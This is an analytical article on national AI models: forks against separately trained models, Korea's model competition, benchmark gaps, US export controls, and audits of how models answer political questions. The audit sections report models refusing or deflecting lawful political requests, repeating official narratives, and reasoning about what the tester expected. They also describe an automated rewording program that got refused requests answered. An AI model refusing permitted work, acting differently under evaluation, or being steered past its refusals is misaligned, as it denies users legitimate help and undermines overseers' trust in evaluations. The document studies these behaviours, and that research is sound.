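The case also offers unusually good evidence of where the answers came from, because xAI publishes many of Grok's standing instructions. Shortly before the incident, the company had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok then produced antisemitic posts in English as well as the insults in Turkish, and xAI removed the instruction. The company said the cause was changes to the software around the model, not the underlying language model. A few sentences outside the weights were apparently enough to change Grok's political behaviour everywhere, so a government that wanted different answers in one country might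 get them without a separate model.

Some countries have blocked AI services for reasons other than values. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT in March 2023 over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks. Countries in Southeast Asia banned Grok over sexualised images. In these cases, the companies changed the product or its rules, and no country got a separate model.

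### Why public statements rarely identify the weights

xAI's openness about its instructions is rare, and most announcements use words that fit several methods. A "localised", "custom" or "tuned" version could be a fork, but a product manager might also use those words for a standing instruction and a new logo. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves out the training recipe, because the company may change the method while keeping the behaviour. A reader can learn from the Spec how ChatGPT should answer in Abu Dhabi, and still not know whether it uses the same weights as ChatGPT in Boston.

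Reports can also become outdated without anyone noticing. Suppose OpenAI did fine-tune a model for the UAE in early 2026. When it released its next global model, it could repeat the fine-tuning, keep the UAE on the old fork, or switch the UAE to the new model with an instruction about dialect and restricted topics. The product might have the same name in all three cases. Semafor's account of the technique, though accurate in February, might no longer describe what officials were using.

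Asking both versions the same questions would help only a little in determining whether OpenAI trained a separate model for the UAE. If only the UAE version defended the monarchy, the cause might still be an instruction rather than training. If both gave the same political answers, the UAE version could still be a fork that OpenAI had trained only to speak Emirati Arabic.

OpenAI could settle the question without releasing the weights by letting an auditor compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights running in each country. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if even one number in a file changes, so matching fingerprints would show that both services used the same weights. If the fingerprints differed, the auditor would also need the training records to find out why, since OpenAI might have updated one country before the other.

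## What national AI programmes build, and on whose models

Outsiders can rarely tell whether OpenAI has changed a model's weights for one country. Government-backed models are easier to classify because most of their makers publish the weights. By January 2026, 43 of 50 such projects outside the United States and China had released weights or promised to, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift article whose writer co-wrote an index of these projects.

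### Counting the projects by path

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compiles an index of national AI projects. The index covers only government-backed projects and excludes the United States and China, according to its method paper, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 185 projects as of June 2026. Most build infrastructure, such as data centres, and only about 63 make or adapt models.

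Of these 63 projects, 21 train a model from scratch and 25 name the existing model they started from. Most of the others have not disclosed a base. From-scratch projects are a third of the total, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts their share at about 40 percent. The figures would agree if the higher one includes projects that both train from scratch and build on an existing model. There were four of these in January, and adding them to the 21 gives 25 of 63, or 40 percent.

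A second index, described in Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*, classes 56 percent of sovereign models as adaptations. In Africa and Central Asia the share is nearly 80 percent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. Adaptations are probably still the majority, but training separate models is more common than its cost at the frontier would suggest.

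One reason is that most of these countries aren't training at the frontier. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models in the CNAS index have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. CNAS finds that the number of from-scratch projects has roughly doubled every year.

Consensus Drift counted 36 uses of a base model in the January data, since some projects use several.

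| Base model | Developer | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (United States) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper, for speech | OpenAI (United States) | 3 |

Llama still appeared in 14 projects in June, so apparently few or no new projects chose it in the first half of 2026. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Qwen, and Kazakhstan built AlemLLM with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

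Developers' own accounts support these labels but show that they are coarse. CNAS lists the Korean model A.X K1 as trained from scratch, and SK Telecom's technical report describes it the same way. CNAS also lists Singapore's SEA-LION as a Qwen project launched in 2023, but its developers adopted Qwen only in 2025, after trying three other starting points.

### Korea's dispute over training from scratch

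South Korea launched its national model project in June 2025. The project aims to match at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The government set it up as a tournament instead of backing one company. Fifteen consortia applied and five won places, according to Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. The government helps the teams with chips, training data and researchers, and eliminates the weakest about every six months. Kan and colleagues put the project's total budget at about $350 million. In the first round, the government spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts.

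According to Digital Today, the science ministry wanted models that their makers had developed themselves from design through pretraining, and its guidance ruled out fine-tuned foreign models. The internet company Naver entered a model that could process pictures and sound as well as text. It had trained the language model itself but took the *encoders* from Alibaba's Qwen. An encoder is a separate network that turns a picture or a recording into numbers the language model can use. Naver called the vision encoder "a kind of tool" and said it could switch to its own, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

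In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver anyway. The vice minister explained that teams could use open-source designs but had to clear the weights completely and retrain with data they had acquired themselves. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) has the fullest account of the ruling. Kan and colleagues write that the rules had been unclear and that the government settled the retraining requirement only after the teams had submitted their models.

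The ruling is stricter than a test of whether a model is a fork or was trained separately. Naver's language model, which wrote the answers, was not derived from Qwen, so the encoders probably gave Alibaba little influence over what the model said about Dokdo. But they left Naver dependent on Alibaba's licence, a risk that The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* raised at the time. By June, Naver had built its own encoders for a small model for military use, according to its *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

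The start-up Motif Technologies later filled a vacant place in the tournament. Its model, Motif 3, got the highest benchmark score of the four in the second round, but the ministry eliminated the company on August 18. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that judges found the model less usable than its rivals. According to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, Motif objected that its 16-point lead over LG on a global index had shrunk to about four points in the official scoring. The three remaining teams each get chips worth about 40 billion won ($30 million) for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

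Motif has fewer than 30 employees. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. That is less than the $20 million a year assumed in the earlier cost example for keeping a vendor-held fork up to date. The comparison is rough because the fork's figure includes staff, but most governments could evidently afford a separate model if they accepted one somewhat behind the frontier.

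Korea also wants to build a frontier model, through a second programme that will start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in public money (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Of this sum, 3.9 trillion won will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won will pay for training data, and participating companies must match the state's investment (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). One professor told Lee that Korean companies and public bodies would probably prefer the frontier model once it existed, and doubted that the older project would still be needed.

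### Models from Switzerland, India, Singapore, Russia and Britain

The table compares one Korean model with national models from five other countries. Four of the six have no base model.

| Model | Parameters | Money or computing | Base | Main stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 519 billion | State grants, plus 73 days on SK Telecom's own chips | None | Less reliance on foreign proprietary models |
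| Apertus (Switzerland) | 8 billion and 70 billion | Public supercomputer, up to 4,096 chips | None | A fully open model that others can inspect |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 106 billion | Computing from the government's IndiaAI Mission | None | Indian languages and national priorities |
| SEA-LION v4 (Singapore) | 27 billion and 32 billion, among others | Part of a S$70 million programme | Gemma 3 and Qwen3 | Southeast Asian languages |
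| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra (Russia) | 702 billion | Sberbank's own supercomputer | None | A Russian-language model under Russian control |
| Jupiter-N (Britain) | 120 billion | About nine hours on eight chips | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super | Welsh, British norms and software tasks |

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in September 2025. They published its weights, training data and methods, and did not train on text from websites whose owners had opted out. They also wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" of values, including neutrality, and used it to train the model on contested questions. Apertus performs well below frontier models, but CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino fine-tuned its own version to translate confidential documents and got better results than with Meta's Llama Scout.

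India's Sarvam AI built its earlier model, Sarvam M, on Mistral Small. It then trained Sarvam 105B and a smaller model from scratch in India, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). The government had given it subsidised time on 4,096 Nvidia chips, which Indian press reports valued at about 990 million rupees ($11 million). The new models' weights are wholly new, but Sarvam AI took prompts for fine-tuning from open datasets and filled the gaps with synthetic ones.

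Singapore moved from training its own models to adapting foreign ones. AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, with at most seven billion parameters. It then retrained Meta's Llama, moved to Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3. SEA-LION's name and purpose stayed the same across these American and Chinese base models. Qwen3 had been trained on 119 languages and dialects, which gave Singapore a better start in languages such as Thai and Malay than a small model of its own could have.

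Russia's Sberbank still trains its own models from scratch. Middle East AI News reports that it built GigaChat 3.1 Ultra on its own Christofari supercomputer. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Russia, but this did not force Russian companies to train from scratch as long as they could download Chinese weights. Yandex, for example, started from Qwen.

Jupiter-N is a British company's project, not a government one, but *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) shows unusually clearly how to turn an existing model into a national version. The project started from Nemotron 3 Super, an American model that does not officially support Welsh. The new training data included Welsh laws and parliamentary debates with their English translations, and 20,000 chat examples that a Chinese model from the Qwen family had translated into Welsh. Another Qwen model used descriptions of social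 norms from a public database to write answers meant to teach British customs. Human judges have not yet checked the cultural results.

Drayson trained only a small set of additional weights, which took 74 chip-hours. SK Telecom's pretraining of A.X K1 took 1.8 to 2.7 million hours on the same type of chip, at least 24,000 times as many. Drayson's figure excludes preparing the data and testing the method on a smaller model.

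The fork answered 36 of 50 science questions in Welsh correctly, and Nemotron answered 27. On 400 general knowledge questions, the fork got 245 right and Nemotron 224. These tests are small enough that, if the two models' errors were independent, chance alone would produce gaps this large about one time in 17 on the first test and one in eight on the second. But a four-billion-parameter version also gained eight points from similar Welsh data, so the improvement is probably real.

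### How far national models trail the frontier

The company Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests in its Intelligence Index. It often changes the tests, and Raschka (2026) warns that a difference between scores from two versions may reflect the tests as much as the models. The frontier and Korean scores from the summer of 2026 are fairly comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the frontier scores in July, and Edaily reported the Korean models' scores, from version 4.1.1, in August. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same scores in July as they had under version 4.1 in June, which suggests that the scoring barely changed.

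| Model | Score | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (United States) | 61 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (United States) | 59 | 97% |
| Kimi K3 (China, open-weight) | 57 | 93% |
| Motif 3 (South Korea) | 47 | 77% |
| Solar Pro 4, by Upstage (South Korea) | 42 | 69% |
| A.X K2, by SK Telecom (South Korea) | 35 | 57% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0, by LG (South Korea) | 31 | 51% |

Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reports that Motif and Upstage had the best scores of any developers outside the United States and China. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the tests, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to 안. But Korea's 95 percent target would have required a score of 58, and Motif 3 scored 11 points below that. The ministry then eliminated Motif.

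Korean officials said in August that the gap had narrowed since the first round. Motif 3 outscored the best open-weight models of June, which had reached 44, but by the time the ministry announced its results, Kimi K3 had raised the open-weight record to 57.

Harder tests also make the gap look wider. In September, Artificial Analysis introduced a tougher version, v4.3, on which Opus 5 scored 51 and the new leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. Opper's vendor page, *Motif 3*, lists the Korean model at 33.6, apparently on that scale. If so, Motif 3's score fell from 77 to 66 percent of Opus 5's, although neither model had changed, and was 63 percent of the new leaders' score. Korea has made progress, but these scores don't establish that it is catching up, and its science minister now speaks of approaching the leading open-weight models instead.

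India is further behind. Sarvam 105B scored 18 in April, more than twice Sarvam M's 8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a free model of similar size, scored 33 on the same version of the test.

The current version of the index, as Raschka describes it, mainly uses English text. It is therefore a poor measure of how well Sarvam handles Tamil or GigaChat handles Russian, which may matter more to their users. For programming or scientific work, however, a user in Seoul or Delhi loses considerable performance by choosing the national model.

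### The American order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most capable models. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Online providers usually know which country a customer is in but not their nationality, which may be why Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of only blocking users abroad.

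Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked Fable 5 first, with a score of 60, but marked it "currently unavailable". The best available model was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, at 56. The two withdrawn models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

Most users therefore lost little capability, and only briefly. The order worried governments because it came with little warning and applied to allies as well as rivals. A ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have had to move it to another model at once. Kan and colleagues say the US government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and they consider it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually stop selling outside developers access to their best models. Anyone running a fork of Llama or their own model could carry on as before.

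It is hard to find programmes that the order caused, despite reports of a worldwide push for sovereign AI. South Korea announced $919 billion of investment in data centres in July, but a plan of that size must have been in preparation well before June. Kan and colleagues expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. In October, the science minister defended the new frontier programme by citing cybersecurity threats and problems that AI could not previously solve. Officials also pointed to Claude Mythos as a sign of how fast the leaders were moving, and worried about its abilities as well as access to it.

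The CNAS data end in June, too early to show whether the order had an effect. Governments had already started 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. The order probably strengthened the case for plans that officials were already making, and it gave them an example that voters could understand. CNAS concluded that Washington should make access to American AI "more predictable, transparent, and reliable".

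### What governments want from a national model

Governments usually give several reasons for a national model at once. CNAS lists security, the economy, culture and autonomy. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from India's Press Information Bureau, calls for AI that is "indigenous, inclusive, and aligned with national priorities", which could cover almost any goal. Governments' spending and the way they judge the results are better evidence of their aims than such statements.

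Infrastructure made up 80 percent of the new projects in the first half of 2026, and a data centre can run a model regardless of the political content of its answers. In Korea's competition, judges awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for users' opinions. The experts considered factors such as development strategy and the effect on Korean industry. None of the published criteria concerned the political or moral content of a model's answers. The complaint about GPT-4's description of Dokdo may have helped start the Korean effort, but it doesn't seem to have influenced the competition's outcome.

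Language has influenced developers' choices more visibly than values have. AI Singapore changed its base model to improve performance in Southeast Asian languages, and Welsh made up about 6 percent of Jupiter-N's training text. Text about British customs made up 0.2 percent, while 84 percent taught the model to carry out tasks on a computer. These shares indicate where Drayson put the effort, but they are only a rough guide to the text's effects, because a small amount of text can change a model's manner.

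Organisations outside government also tend to emphasise control. *The State of Sovereign AI* (Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Linux Foundation, found that the main reasons for interest in sovereign AI were control of data (72 percent) and national security (69 percent). The foundation, which promotes open-source software, published the survey ten months before the American order.

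Russia is the clearest exception, because it plans to test models for traditional values before granting them official status. Switzerland is in between. A charter sets values for its Apertus model, but other models in the country don't have to follow it.

A government's motive affects whether it makes sense to fork an existing model or train one from scratch. A fork is enough for a government that wants better Thai or Welsh. It is also enough for one that fears an American company will cut off a service, because the government can keep the fork's weights at home. Only a government that expects to lose future open-weight releases, or that wants control over the pretraining text, needs to train from scratch. CNAS attributes the growth in from-scratch models to the fear of being cut off from foreign providers, so that growth is weak evidence that value mandates are splitting models into national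 versions. Separately trained models may still answer political questions differently because their makers chose different text.

### When a supplier stops releasing weights

If the base model's developer stops publishing new weights, the makers of a fork can keep retraining their copy, but they don't get a better base. Kan and colleagues imagine an organisation in 2028 that must keep its data on its own machines and is stuck with a 2027 model because nobody has released a newer one it can use.

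Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Taiwan's TAIDE and Chile's Latam-GPT all started from Meta's Llama, and their developers may have to find another supplier. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the company's new model, Muse Spark, "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". In Meta's internal reviews, the model's chemical and biological capabilities crossed a high-risk threshold before the company added protections. By September a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, six points above the third-best open-weight model. Consensus Drift reports that Alibaba is also signalling a more closed approach to Qwen.

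Suppliers can keep offering models but tighten the terms. Moonshot requires any business that earns more than $20 million a year from serving models to negotiate a separate agreement before it offers Kimi K3. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the European Union. Governments can also interfere. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in July 2026 a White House adviser said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, and that the US treasury secretary threatened sanctions. A country that had chosen Kimi K3 as its base would still have the weights, but might hesitate to keep using them if that put its banks or companies at risk of sanctions.

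The easiest solution is to switch to another base model, and several developers have done so. Drayson's previous model was a fork of Qwen, and Jupiter-N applies the same method to Nemotron. The Welsh laws and debates can be reused with any base. But 22 percent of the training examples were generated by Nemotron to keep the model from losing old skills while it learned new ones, and these would have to be generated again with the next base. Drayson also reused some of Nvidia's post-training data for this purpose, so switching is harder if the new supplier publishes weights but not data. A new base may also come with its own restrictions, which a later section examines.

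The second option is to train from scratch, as Sarvam did after first building on a Mistral model. The UAE built its reasoning model K2-Think on Qwen 2.5 in 2025, then based the successor, K2 Think V2, on its own model.

A country could also use another country's national model. Korea requires the teams in its competition to publish their work, and the Korean model Motif 3 scored higher than the two best American open-weight models of the time, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Of the 50 projects in the January data, 26 had licences with few restrictions. If Meta and Alibaba close their models, a government in Africa or Latin America might fork a Korean one.

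Even a country that trains its own model from scratch depends on foreign hardware. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and Korea's frontier programme will spend 83 percent of its public money on chips. The United States controls exports of advanced chips under the same body of law that it used against Anthropic's models in June.

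## Audits comparing how models from different countries answer

Few national AI programmes publish rules for a model's political answers, but models from different countries may still answer differently. Researchers audit this by putting the same questions to many models and comparing the replies. Most of these audits concern China, the only country with both a detailed value mandate and many widely used models.

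### How often Chinese models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (February 2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nearly every model each question 100 times, in separate conversations. Most of the models are now old. Pan and Xu tested seven in 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

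When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the other five models, which were OpenAI models and versions of Meta's Llama 2, refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter replies, with BaiChuan's averaging only 172 characters, and their replies were still shorter on average after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

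The difference in accuracy is less consistent. Pan and Xu called a reply completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. A reply about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she was a journalist who had been arrested. DeepSeek failed this test about 22 percent of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed only about 8 percent of the time, within the 6 to 10 percent range of the non-Chinese models. BaiChuan's low figure may be misleading because the model answered so few questions. If the 8 percent is a share of all its replies, including refusals, about a fifth of its answers were completely inaccurate.

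Some of the errors match official positions. According to one model, there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Another model's answer described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites. Other errors are harder to interpret. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A developer is unlikely to have trained the model to give that answer, so it may have been a fabrication caused by too little training data about Liu.

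### Whether technology or markets could explain the gap

Chinese models might refuse more questions for reasons unrelated to regulation. Their developers may use different training text, serve customers with different tastes, or have less money and computing power. Pan and Xu tested these explanations with two comparisons.

They first asked the same questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between the Chinese models and the others. This suggests that Chinese text was not the main cause, because the models should then have refused much more often in Chinese.

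The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss openly. This is good evidence against a purely technical explanation, because a developer short of chips or engineers would probably have trouble with all kinds of questions, not mainly the ones censors care about.

It is weaker evidence against the other two explanations. Censors delete text about sensitive topics, so a model trained on Chinese websites would have the largest gaps in knowledge on the same topics that a regulator wants it to avoid. Those gaps could also appear in its English answers. And some Chinese customers, especially businesses, may prefer a chatbot that avoids sensitive politics but discusses history freely. Still, a model trained on little text about a subject usually gives a vague or false answer, so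 open refusals are more likely to come from post-training or a filter.

Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. The regulation may explain the gap, but ChatGLM also originated at a university, and academic developers may have been less inclined to censor it. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the gap.

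### The same request in three places

Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Their overall comparison of Chinese and American models, which found the gap of 18.4 percentage points reported earlier, is inconclusive because with only four models from each country, one or two unusual ones can produce a large difference. They checked this by calculating the gap for all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models Chinese and the other four American. About 17 of the 70 labellings gave a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243).

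The result is also hard to interpret because the political requests in that comparison asked for help with abuses such as rigging elections, censoring the press and persecuting ethnic groups. A model may refuse such requests because of ordinary safety training rather than a bias toward the Chinese state.

Their experiment with place names avoids both problems by changing only where a lawful political activity takes place. It used 216 requests, and the table shows the percentage that models openly refused in English.

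| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi offered a practical plan when a user wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but declined and pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

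The Chinese models refused 62 percentage points more often when the request was set in China than when it was set in a foreign democracy. The American models also refused more often when the request was set in China, by 23 points.

Half of the requests were for help organising other people, for example in a strike, a boycott or a petition. The rest were for help with research or writing that one person could do alone. Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of the organising requests and 32.6 percent of the solitary ones. Even when the user backed a government policy, refusals rose from 23.6 percent for solitary tasks to 53.7 percent for organising. For opponents, they rose from 41.7 to 65.7 percent. Organising a non-political event, such as a book drive for a library, raised refusals by only 8 points.

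This pattern resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring crowds together. The models are less selective than those censors, since they also refused about 42 percent of the solitary requests from opponents. These refusals did not result from confusing criticism with organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three completed the task and correctly classified solitary criticism 95 percent of the time.

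China's standard doesn't obviously require all these refusals. A request for a peaceful petition supporting a government policy is hard to fit under subversion, separatism or any other listed risk. Developers may refuse such requests because the regulator can punish them for a harmful answer but is less likely to punish them for an unnecessary refusal. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation plausible, but they can't rule out that the refusals come from training data, or from safety training whose effects spread to related subjects.

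### Deflection and official answers

Counting only refusals understates how often these models fail to help. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese. The effect of organising hardly changed, at 29 points compared with 27 in English, but the gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. One reason is that the models deflected more often, sending users to official channels or giving heavily qualified replies in 23 percent of their political answers, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese, but it remains smaller than in English.

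Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" in short replies, so they would have missed most deflections. Their refusal rates therefore probably understate how often Chinese models withheld an answer.

The refusal rates may also overstate how much the models withhold from a determined user. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, an automated program reworded requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, and the models then answered 74.5 percent of them. Claude and Gemini continued to refuse much more often. These results are preliminary, and the program was more persistent than most people would be.

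Newer Chinese models often give the official answer instead of refusing. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, an October audit by the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked current models hundreds of open-ended questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many of them, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the government's position. China's refusal test encourages this by limiting how many ordinary political questions a model may refuse. Chinese models don't always give the official answer, however. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others.

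The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found that between 17 and 41 percent of the answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the remaining cases, the models repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused. Aleph Alpha competes with these companies, and the results depend on what the judge counts as balanced.

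NIST, the US government's standards institute, has run similar tests and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The American models were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). A ratio like this can make a small problem look large, because a rise from 1 to 4 percent and one from 20 to 80 percent are both fourfold. A later NIST evaluation is more informative because it gives an actual rate. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, so the model departed from the party line most of the time. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and the US government has a stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones.

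### Differences between companies and languages

An audit of refusals reveals little about models that answer almost everything. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's apparent opinion of the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

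Asking models about public figures is closer to normal use than giving them a political questionnaire, since a student may well ask who Edward Snowden is. One weakness is that each model rates its own answers, so a model that treats praise of a leader as neutral will also rate that praise as neutral.

Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably than American models answering in English did. The American models gave more favorable ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. This comparison changes both the model's country and the language, but separate analyses found that each made a difference. Models from Arab countries differed most from the others, and rated people associated with human rights and equality lower.

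Silma, a Saudi fork of Google's Gemma, ended up at the same extreme as Jais, which developers in the United Arab Emirates pretrained themselves. Google's Gemini was near the opposite extreme. This suggests that a fork can move a long way from its American origins. The evidence is limited because Buyl and colleagues tested each model only in the languages it supports, so answering in Arabic may account for much of the similarity between Silma and Jais.

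Models from the same country also differed. Google's model gave higher ratings to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's favoured those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model gave more pro-China answers than Alibaba's, perhaps because Baidu concentrates on customers at home and Alibaba wants to compete abroad. Since both companies are subject to the same rules, the rules alone can't explain the difference.

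Buyl and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, but models from different countries still overlap in Ozerov's scores. Ozerov scores each model on how far it agrees with official Chinese positions, portrays the Chinese government favourably or sides with its authority. The chart appears to list models from most to least favourable, with Upstage's Korean model Solar Pro 4 above four Chinese ones. This shows that a developer's nationality can be a poor predictor of a model's score, but it isn't evidence of Chinese influence on Solar Pro 4.

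The user's language also affects the answers. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Ozerov also added a standing instruction that identified the user as a company in a particular country. Identifying the company as American generally made the answers less favourable to China, while placing it in mainland China made some models' answers more favourable.

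People in different countries can therefore get different answers from the same weights, even if nobody has made a national version. The result also supports the case for overlays, since a single sentence about location changed the model's answers without specifying what they should be. It doesn't show that a stronger instruction would satisfy a regulator.

Some versions of Qwen that others had fine-tuned gave answers that were less favourable to China than the original model's, though the original's positions sometimes reappeared.

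Audit results can depend as much on how the auditor asks as on which model answers. When Ozerov required a yes or no, some results changed substantially, and models more often reasoned about what the tester expected. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, they usually became less favourable to China. In ordinary work, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, used terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a November report that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Ozerov's results support that concern, but the OpenAI example shows it applies to American models too.

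### American models and authoritarian leaders

American models are sometimes reluctant to criticise foreign governments that punish criticism at home. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek in March 2026 and published the results in July as *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks, in English and from Australia, where making them is legal. The models refused 34 percent of requests for material criticising Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, but only 14 percent of the same requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

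The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of requests that eight of the ten refused.

| Model | Five freer places | Five restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

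By this measure, two American models look much like the Chinese ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stricter than either. It refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but made all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro told the Australian user that it couldn't violate Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the king. But Gemini 3 Flash, from the same company, refused none of the requests, so a developer can evidently avoid the problem.

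Taiwan didn't fit the pattern. It has strong protections for speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other freer countries. The Board's table lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing 25 percent of the Taiwan requests, but the Board writes that it refused none. The totals match the text if the table's labels for the Gemini and DeepSeek models are swapped, in which case the 25 percent belongs to DeepSeek-V3.2.

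A model can refuse to mock a government without supporting it. The Board also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions, and they declined 41 percent of the time for both restrictive and freer countries. When they answered, they were less likely to say that users should support restrictive governments than freer ones. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, but 57 percent of those replies mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for freer countries. The replies about restrictive governments often seem to have been based on the danger to protesters.

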